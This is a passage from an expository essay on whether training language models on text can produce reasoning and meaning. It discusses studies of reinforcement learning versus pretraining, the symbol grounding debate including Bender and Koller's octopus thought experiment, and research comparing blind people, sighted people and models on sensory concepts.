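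Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. If language and thought are separate in people, a system could master one without the other. Mahowald and colleagues found that language models had surprisingly good formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy and often needed specialised training or additional tools.

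The second finding is out of date as a description of what models can do in mathematics and in puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. It has held up better as a claim about what word prediction teaches, because the systems that now do well on these tests had the kind of additional training that Mahowald and colleagues thought necessary. The brain evidence doesn't settle what word prediction can teach, because a network trained to predict text could develop separate parts for language and reasoning, as people have.

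### Which part of the training gets the credit

Astra's training went well beyond human text and human ratings, so its scores can't show that those alone can produce reasoning. To find out what each stage of training contributes, researchers have to compare the model before and after that stage.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for training on checked outcomes. They let each model try a problem *k* times and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

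$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the expected share of problems solved at least once falls from 92% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

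Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems the small model could solve.

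This result is often cited to downplay reinforcement learning, but it also strengthens the case for next-token prediction, because it suggests that the reasoning comes from pretraining. However, base models are not always trained only on human text. The pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 models, which the study used most, included mathematics written by earlier Qwen models.

The main rebuttal is that a base model may reach correct answers by guessing. Answers in the American competition AIME, one of the tests in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone picking at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure,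 a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, so it earns more reward on average, and training makes it more probable. The argument assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that training can create a method the model never used.

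Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. These samples are small, but their programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Wen, Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, with some checks by hand. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' success on problems with short answers.

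A later experiment suggests why ordinary training may fail to extend a model's range. The usual algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a stage in which the model first learned from a teacher's written solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability. They repeated the cycle three times. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The model learned new methods by predicting the tokens of the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning then made it use those methods reliably.

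Other experiments control what the model knows beforehand. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic problems in which random labels replaced the numbers and changed with each problem. A small model had to find either the result of a series of steps or, given the result, the starting number. It first learned from written examples with two to five steps to work forward through the steps, backward from the end, or both. It then trained on checked answers to problems with six to nine steps.

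Models that could use only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while those that could use both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. They also got better at carrying out the methods, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) got a result that seems to conflict with this one, as Qu (2026) describes in *Primitives and Paths*. Their models first learned separate functions, such as *f* and *g*, without seeing any combination of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to work out *f*(*g*(*x*)) and to transfer this to new settings. The disagreement is partly about words, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of known steps as an improvement of an old method. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that their models learned to combine remembered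 facts with facts in the prompt only if they had already mastered using each separately.

Qu proposes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In his tests on three small models, being able to carry out each step was not enough. Models that never produced a complete solution during training could fail to improve at all, but training them beforehand on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps allowed large gains.

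On this evidence, next-token prediction produces most of the component skills, and training on checked outcomes selects among them, makes them reliable and sometimes combines them in new ways. The largest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning was short by the standards of leading developers. Longer training with more exploration might achieve more, as Yue and colleagues themselves suggest. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on Astra because OpenAI has not released its base model.

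## Whether words can have meaning without contact with the world

A skeptic can accept all these test results and still hold that a language model's words mean nothing, because nothing connects them to the world. The usual name for this is a lack of grounding, and people use the phrase for three different claims. Suppose that a model writes "Boil the eggs for ten minutes":

- The word "eggs" in its output does not refer to eggs, and only the reader makes that connection.
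- The model does not understand the sentence.
- The model will fail at some task, such as telling a cook what to do when an egg cracks in the pan.

Only the claim about failure concerns an ability, so it is the only one an experimenter can test directly by giving the model a task. The claims about reference and understanding could be true of a model that never gives bad advice. Reference and understanding also differ from each other, since a road sign refers to a town without understanding anything.

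### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and he raised it about AI programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

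According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed to solve the problem by grounding a basic set of symbols in two kinds of sensory representation. One is a copy of what reaches the senses, and the other keeps only the features that identify a category. A system could then build the rest of the language by combining these symbols. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a definition what a zebra is. So Harnad required only some words to connect directly to something outside language.

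The dictionary example makes it plausible that definitions alone don't tell a reader what the characters refer to. Even without knowing this, a patient reader could learn which words are synonyms, and could answer a written question about birds by copying out the right definition. A dictionary is also a poor sample of a language, since it contains few arguments, recipes or accounts of accidents.

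Language models learn from how people use words in text, and they compute with lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of applying hand-written rules to symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this alone solves Harnad's problem, because vectors learned from text seem to connect words only to other words. They call this new version the vector grounding problem.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

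Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, predicted that learning language without grounding would lead to failure. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, which knows no English and can't see the islands, taps the cable. It notices which words occur in similar contexts and learns to predict B's replies to A very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

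As long as A writes about daily life, the octopus may well pass as B, because the purpose of such messages is mostly social. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks B how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it could build things underwater. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail at this point.

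Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. A learner that has only linguistic form, such as marks on a page or sounds, has only one side of this relation. From this definition, they conclude that such a learner can't work out the relation, however clever it is and however much text it reads.

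Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to what Millière and Buckner call linguistic meaning, which stays the same whoever is speaking. "It's cold in here" is always about temperature, though a speaker may use it to ask someone to close the window. Bender and Koller hold that neither the linguistic meaning nor the request can be learned from form alone.

The argument that the octopus would fail to help with the bear also assumes that nobody can give useful answers in new situations without connecting words to things. Bender and Koller defend this assumption by pointing out that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a learner that can't memorise every case may find a general method instead, as Branwen argued about sums. We need evidence, not just a definition of meaning, to know whether text contains enough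 information for a learner to find a general method of giving advice about sticks and bears.

The story makes failure seem more likely than it would be for a language model, because the octopus has read only two people's messages. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. This follows from their definition, since a million more expressions would still contain no intentions. But the amount matters a lot to A, because a large library includes advice on bears, knots and spears.

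Bender and Koller also describe a model that has read all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what any program does when it runs. If asked to run one, the model would have no basis for an answer. They concede that many collections of code include unit tests, which state what result a piece of code should give, and that a learner that could interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing has counterparts to unit tests, such as worked sums and repair manuals that tell the reader what should happen next.

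### What text-trained models have done since

When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, it generated, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the octopus. Their version no longer includes the prediction that the octopus will fail, only the claim that its messages have no meaning of their own.

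A plausible answer about how to build a catapult is weaker evidence of understanding than instructions that have produced a working one. Today's leading assistants are also a poor test of Bender and Koller's argument, because they have learned from images and human ratings as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from data that go beyond form.

GPT-3 is a better test because it learned from text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who drew small worlds as grids of text characters. They showed GPT-3 how words such as "left" or "north" applied to a few of these grids. The model could then apply the words to new grids, and could also use related direction words that were not among the examples. It also succeeded in rotated worlds, where the usual directions no longer held. Smaller models could not generalise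 in this way. GPT-3 still needed to see some pairings of words and grids before it could work out many of the others.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of physical objects. A text-only model fails this test simply because it can't see the objects, so it is more informative to ask how much it would have to learn to pass. In another experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, Merullo and colleagues (2023) connected a vision model to a language model by training only a linear projection, a simple mapping that multiplies and adds, and the language model could often write accurate captions. Such a simple mapping can do little to reorganise the visual input, so the language model must already have organised its representations in a way that suited that input.

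Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) found that they could map between the representations of 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images. Larger models matched better. Training on text had given the language models much of the structure needed for a link to vision, even though they had never been shown what anything looks like.

Bender and Koller foresaw a similar difficulty with translation. Some models learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these models became as accurate as models trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply could be used to defend their claim about meaning against almost any success, but the claim would then no longer predict that models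 will fail.

### What proofs establish about learning from form

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) made the unit-test question precise. A programmer who writes `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3` asserts that `x` and `3` have the same value at that point. Since programmers usually write assertions that are true, a reader of enough code could learn which expressions are equal. The paper assumes the learner has an even better source, one that gives the correct answer to any question about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must find a representation for each expression from which one can tell, in any context, whether two expressions are equal.

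This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and checks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and represents the expression by that string's position in the list. For "2+2", the first match might be "4". "3+1" has the same first match, so it gets the same number, which shows that the two are equal.

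The method fails when values depend on context, as with pronouns in English or variables in a program. In the paper's example, each program contains a visible number *n* and a function that tests whether *n* is less than a secret number *M*. *M* is the same in every program and may be infinite. The learner has to work out in which programs the function returns "True".

Suppose the learner asks about *n* = 10, *n* = 1,000 and *n* = 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. *M* may be infinite, so that the answer is always yes, or it may be 1,000,001, so that the answer changes at the next number. The learner can ask about larger numbers, but however many questions it asks, some larger finite *M* will fit all the answers. So no procedure that stops after finitely many questions is right for every possible *M*.

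The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that contact with the world would help. Someone who could run the programs would learn from each run whether *n* is less than *M*, which is the same information the assertion gives. After any finite number of runs, that person would be just as unsure whether *M* is infinite, because finite evidence can't settle a question about infinitely many cases.

The standard of success is also very strict, since the learner must be right about every number, however large. If *n* has an upper limit, the problem becomes easy. The learner can ask about the middle of the range, discard half and repeat, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on the speaker's situation.

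A later paper, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022), shows how text can carry information about meaning even without explicit assertions. It proves that an ideal model's probabilities can be used to determine whether one sentence entails another. A sentence entails another if the second must be true when the first is, as "a dog is barking" entails "an animal is making a noise".

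The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of the text perfectly and that the writers follow principles of cooperative communication that the philosopher Paul Grice described. One of these principles is not to say more than the listener needs, so a writer who has just said that a dog is barking has little reason to add that an animal is making a noise. What writers leave out is therefore a clue to what their sentences entail. The researchers also recovered entailments from a language model that they trained on text from writers who follow these principles.

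Real writers repeat themselves, exaggerate and lie, and no real model is ideal, so the result doesn't guarantee that a given model has learned these relations. But it refutes the claim that the distribution of sentences can't carry any information about their meaning. That information is about how sentences relate to each other, so someone who doubts that text alone can connect words to the world can still accept the proof.

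### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Some philosophers hold that relations of this kind are most of what meaning is. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version of this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, where a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which people do not learn by looking at examples. Someone who knows what follows from a number being prime, and what rules out its being prime, knows what "prime" means.

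Meaning can also differ from reference for ordinary things. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people understood both phrases long before they knew this. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns.

Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They also argue that nobody can tell whether a model does so from its architecture, training data or objective, because conceptual role depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. This argument rules out both Bender and Koller's inference from the training data and the inference that a model has concepts just because it predicts text well.

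Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations among words can't determine what the words are about. Many networks of concepts are consistent, and something has to settle which one fits our world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written. Most people would then write with their "left" hand and British drivers would keep to the "right", but the pattern of relations would be the same. A reader who knew only the pattern could not tell which word went with which side.

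This is a serious objection to a purely relational theory of reference, but the missing link between "left" and the actual side might not cause any failure in conversation. A model that learned from real text would write "turn left" where a person would, and a driver who followed its directions would arrive. The missing link would matter if someone connected the model to a steering wheel, but a single labelled turn would then be enough to teach it which side is which.

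Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a few words need no link to things. The logical words "and" and "or" are examples, because their whole meaning lies in which conclusions they permit.

### How a model's states could refer

Most theories of how a mental state can be about something appeal to causes and history. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these theories to language models. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a process of learning or selection has kept the state because it carries that information.

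Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire. Cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges in what a person sees. Evolution selected these cells for detecting edges, and that history sets a standard that smoke lacks, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error.

By this account, sensory experience doesn't solve the problem on its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but these would also be representations inside the model. One would still have to explain how they come to be about football. The same objection applies to Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in sensory representations.

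Text can supply the causal link because it comes from people who interact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, argue similarly that people can refer to the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that has used his name, and that models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him too.

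The history is harder to supply, because next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to human feedback. When raters prefer truthful answers, training keeps internal states that help the model produce them, and the truth of those answers depends on the world. On their account, a false answer from such a model is an error about the world, not just improbable text.

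This argument is weaker when raters don't check the facts, as in the largest-desert example, because the facts then don't affect the selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can have the function of representing something and still often be wrong, as when a prey animal repeatedly mistakes a rustle for a predator. But real predators shaped the animal's response. Feedback has a comparable link to the world only if the facts at least sometimes affect what raters approve. The link is often more direct when an answer key or a working program determines the reward.

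Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory also separates reference from ability. A base model and its preference-trained version might give the same correct answer about uranium, yet only the second would clearly refer to uranium. They allow, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough for reference in some cases, such as the Othello model, whose internal representation of the board helped it predict moves. They also think that examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of accuracy.

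In a blog post about the 2026 journal version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a model's state can refer to something even if the model understands nothing and has no mind. They add that the state's content may not match human concepts, because a model might divide up the world in whatever way helped it during training. One reader objects in a comment that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. That is true, but the post doesn't claim that models understand anything.

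Philosophers still disagree about reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only the link to things in the world matters here but considers the problem unsolved. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the claim in its title. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if models' states refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to pick out things leaves traces in language that training turns into stable numerical relations.

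Harnad returned to the question after ChatGPT appeared, in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation with GPT-4. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, which comes through words and derives from direct grounding. He also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. One requires only conversation that nobody can tell from a person's, and he places GPT-4's ability in this category. The other also requires the system to interact with things in the world as a robot, and to have its words grounded in that ability.

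The uranium example can hide a difference that matters under Harnad's distinction. A person who learns about uranium from a book has already handled metal and stones, whereas a text-only model has learned everything secondhand. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on human beings is a substantial difference from the biological case but, unlike the skeptic, do not think it prevents reference.

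### If the skeptic is right about reference

In 2021 language models still regularly lapsed into incoherence, which made it easier to treat a lack of meaning and a lack of ability as the same problem. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts and colleagues asked whether these lapses showed an inherent limit. They concluded that skepticism about future models' understanding might be premature, because they knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, but they also thought it far from obvious that the models ever would. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

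Even if the skeptic is right that a model's words refer to nothing, the training-objective argument is unaffected, because it requires only that a model match the results of a human ability, including on new cases. Whether a proof about prime numbers is valid doesn't depend on what its symbols refer to. A model's proof could therefore be valid even if someone refused to call the model's procedure reasoning because it isn't about anything.

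A lack of reference should matter least in mathematics and logic, since their terms get most of their meaning from relations that text can state in full. It could matter more when no person is there to connect the words to things. A cook who reads "boil the eggs" supplies the eggs and the pan and judges whether the water is boiling, whereas a robot with the same instructions has to do all of this itself. A theory of reference doesn't predict how well the robot will do, which depends on how much people's writing conveys about eggs and boiling water, and on what the robot can learn from its sensors and its own attempts.

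## What the body contributes to human concepts, and how much of it text carries

People who write about boiling eggs have usually handled some. Defenders of the embodied view agree that such experience matters to thought, but they make claims of very different strength:

- Bodies shape which concepts people acquire.
- Concepts consist partly of sensory and motor states.
- Thought is impossible without a body.

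### How strong the claim has to be

Hardly anyone disputes that bodies shape concepts. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* mentions handedness and gravity among the influences. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson extended the idea to abstract thought. On their account, people describe prices as rising because they have seen that adding more of something raises its level, as when water fills a glass.

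This is compatible with the training-objective argument, because people write with the concepts they have acquired. Lakoff and Johnson took much of their evidence from everyday phrases, which are common in the training text. A model can learn from these phrases that a price that has risen may level off or fall, even though the model has never watched the level rise in a glass as it fills.

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made the stronger claim that thinking about a cup partly re-runs the states a person was in when seeing and holding cups. In support of this tradition, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites brain studies in which action words engaged areas that control movement. That activity could be part of understanding a word like "kick", or it could be a result of understanding it, as when someone's mouth waters after reading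 a menu.

If Barsalou is right, a model trained only on text doesn't have human concepts. That would refute the training-objective argument only if sensory and motor states let people do things that a model couldn't learn to do from text.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that cognition is an activity of a living body in its surroundings. If this means that no system without a body can think, it contradicts the argument's conclusion. But a bodiless system that solves new reasoning problems is evidence against that claim, and it can solve them even if a defender of the claim says it isn't really thinking.

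The embodied view therefore refutes the argument only if bodies give people information that some ability requires and that text doesn't carry. Researchers can test this by studying people who lack a sense, and models that have no senses.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. He wrote that such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe the word referred to their texture.

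Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort 30 animals, named on cards, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, blind and sighted people's piles agreed at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for color.

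Kim and colleagues conclude that blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. They gave bats, for instance, the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inference works less well for color, since pigs and flamingos are both pink, and color was where blind and sighted participants disagreed most. If the blind participants had relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on color, because sighted participants described it far more consistently than shape or texture.

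The blind participants lacked some detailed knowledge of animal size. The average size rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual blind participants agreed with a reference group of sighted people only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for other sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that both groups knew elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. People seldom have a reason to put that fact into words, though anyone could.

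Many blind participants in research on color understood how color works without knowing the colors of particular things. This is nearly the reverse of what Locke predicted, since he expected blind people to learn facts about color without understanding it. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) examined what people born blind know about how color works. According to the National Eye Institute's summary (2021), they understand that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. Yet in one study only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did.

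Some associations that seem to come from seeing can also come, at least partly, from other sources. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

When blind people's concepts differ from sighted people's, the difference need not be a deficit. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagree more about which birds are alike than about which places are. But sighted people in industrial societies judge animals largely by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to behavior and habitat.

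These studies count against the claim that people need sight to have concepts of visible things. They are much weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all, because blind people can touch, hear and move. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for objects people can handle, but less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. Their concepts still drew on bodily experience. Color is the best test of what language alone can convey, because nothing people hear or feel closely resembles it.

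### How models rate words

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, which has many colors to please children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need them.

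Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colors to the objects for which color is useful. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's correlated at 0.59 with that group's. The estimates of GPT-4 correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. GPT-4 explained its estimate for manuals with a phrase that began "Most I've seen", as a sighted writer would.

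Other researchers have recovered sensory structure from language models. Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that models predict human sensory judgements in six modalities. Hauptman and colleagues cite this work alongside studies in which models reconstructed the similarities between colors, such as red being closer to orange than to green. A model can learn such relations from text even if nothing looks red to it.

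The broadest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found large gaps between four models' ratings of about 4,400 words and those of thousands of people. Some ratings were about emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a thing through each sense, or by moving each part of the body. For "flower", a person might rate how much they experience it by smelling, or with the torso.

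The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no clear evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Model did as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | Pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Touch, smell, vision | 4 of 24 |
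| Motor | Actions of the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor successes. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reports how closely ratings from GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, correlated with people's average ratings. For how good or bad a thing is, both models' correlations exceeded 0.90. For actions of the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For vision, it was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

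Xu and colleagues think that much of this improvement came from images, which GPT-4 had trained on and GPT-3.5 had not. The improvement was largest for the features most closely linked to vision in people's ratings. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. The figure was only 26% for Google's Gemini, which had trained on images, compared with PaLM, which had not.

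This evidence is suggestive at best. The models in each pair differ in much more than whether they trained on images, and their developers have disclosed little about the other differences. GPT-3.5 also left little room for improvement on pleasantness, which has little to do with vision, so some of the pattern could have appeared without training on images. The two research groups also classify GPT-4 differently. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. If that version also trained on images, its estimates of color are weaker evidence about what language conveys.

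To test whether more text can close the gap, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on others. Before this training, the model's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee a match. The researchers also measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words were similar across all the senses and body parts. This agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after the training, and to 0.58 for English words when the model was trained on Dutch ratings.

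The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on the ratings in question-and-answer form helped much less, so the effect depended heavily on the training task.

The model did not acquire a body during this training, so much of its earlier gap came from missing information that ordinary text rarely includes but a list of numbers could supply. Xu and colleagues had suggested that the match was especially poor on movement either because people rarely describe their movements or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. For ratings, this result favors the first explanation. It also shows that ratings measure little of sensory experience, since someone could memorise how strongly people associate flowers with smell and still not know what a rose smells like.

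Models also differ from people in what they mention when asked an open-ended question. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 recent models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers by type. Compared with people, the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, although two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

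When the researchers asked for ratings of nouns on 14 features instead, the best model reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 for people, and on this task larger models did better. So the models had much of this knowledge, but when they answered freely, they didn't use it as people do. Developers train assistants to answer in a certain style, which might explain part of the difference. An unusual list also doesn't imply poor reasoning, since a lawyer who thinks of "court" before "anger" can still recognise an unjust verdict.

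### Whether words can teach whatever words can test

These ratings are a verbal test, so they bear on Mahoney's suggestion that people can learn through words anything a judge can test through words. In his example, most people learn the color of the sky by looking up, but a blind person who has been told can answer just as well. He accepts that nobody learns to swim, recognise a particular face or identify a new smell from words alone, but he doubts that anyone could devise a verbal test for such knowledge.

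The suggestion is almost trivially true in one sense, because a teacher can write down the questions and answers of a written test for the learner. Wu and colleagues did roughly this with their ratings.

Recognising a face is less of an exception than Mahoney supposed. A computer can turn a photograph into text by listing the brightness of every point, and a judge could ask whose face the list describes. A person could hardly answer, but a network could presumably learn to from enough labelled lists, since image-recognition networks learn from the same numbers. Face recognition can therefore be tested in text, and text could in principle teach a learner to pass the test. But almost nobody writes such lists, and a model has to learn from what people have written.

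Swimming shows the same gap between what people could write and what they do write. The judge can't make a contestant swim, but can ask why a beginner's legs sink, which coaches have explained many times. The judge could also ask which muscles tighten first when someone floating on their back lifts one hand out of the water. A swimmer can get into a pool and find out. If nobody has written the answer down, a text-only model has to guess or work it out from physics and anatomy. Mahoney's principle still holds, because someone could have told the model the answer, but it doesn't help a model that wasn't told.

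What people write is also a skewed sample of what they know. Writers mention unusual colors more often than expected ones, and Hauptman and colleagues report that, as a result, smaller models sometimes give green as the color of bananas. Larger models usually get such facts right. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, colors that many blind people have never had reason to learn. This is probably because it was trained on far more language than anyone can hear.

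A judge can test abstraction, multi-step reasoning and planning largely in words. So even though we can't teach someone to swim by letter, that is a poor reason to think that text can't teach these abilities. A defender of the embodied view has to show that these abilities depend on facts people know through their bodies and don't write down.

### Text as a store of abstractions

One explanation for the models' success incorporates much of the embodied view. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the training text contains the products of people's sensory, motor and social experience, so a model can use them without having had that experience. The paper describes this as a way around the grounding problem, not a solution to it. It works only on subjects where the text has enough consistent and accurate examples.

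Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, explains why these products are useful to a predictor. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and how the lock broke, but the sentence contains what the owner most needs to know. Rothschild argues that this compression makes general reasoning feasible for a computer, because there are far fewer possible next words than possible next video frames.

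In support, he claims that only systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. He says that a system that learned new video games as quickly as people do without such training, for example, would prove him wrong. Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is not a counterexample, because Astra had trained on trillions of tokens of text.

Rothschild's argument is about efficiency, but people chose what to leave out, and their choices reflect what matters to people who ride bicycles and can lose them. So the embodied view could be right about where concepts come from and still be wrong about what a learner needs to use them. For example, a pupil can learn to use negative numbers in a few weeks, though mathematicians took centuries to accept them.

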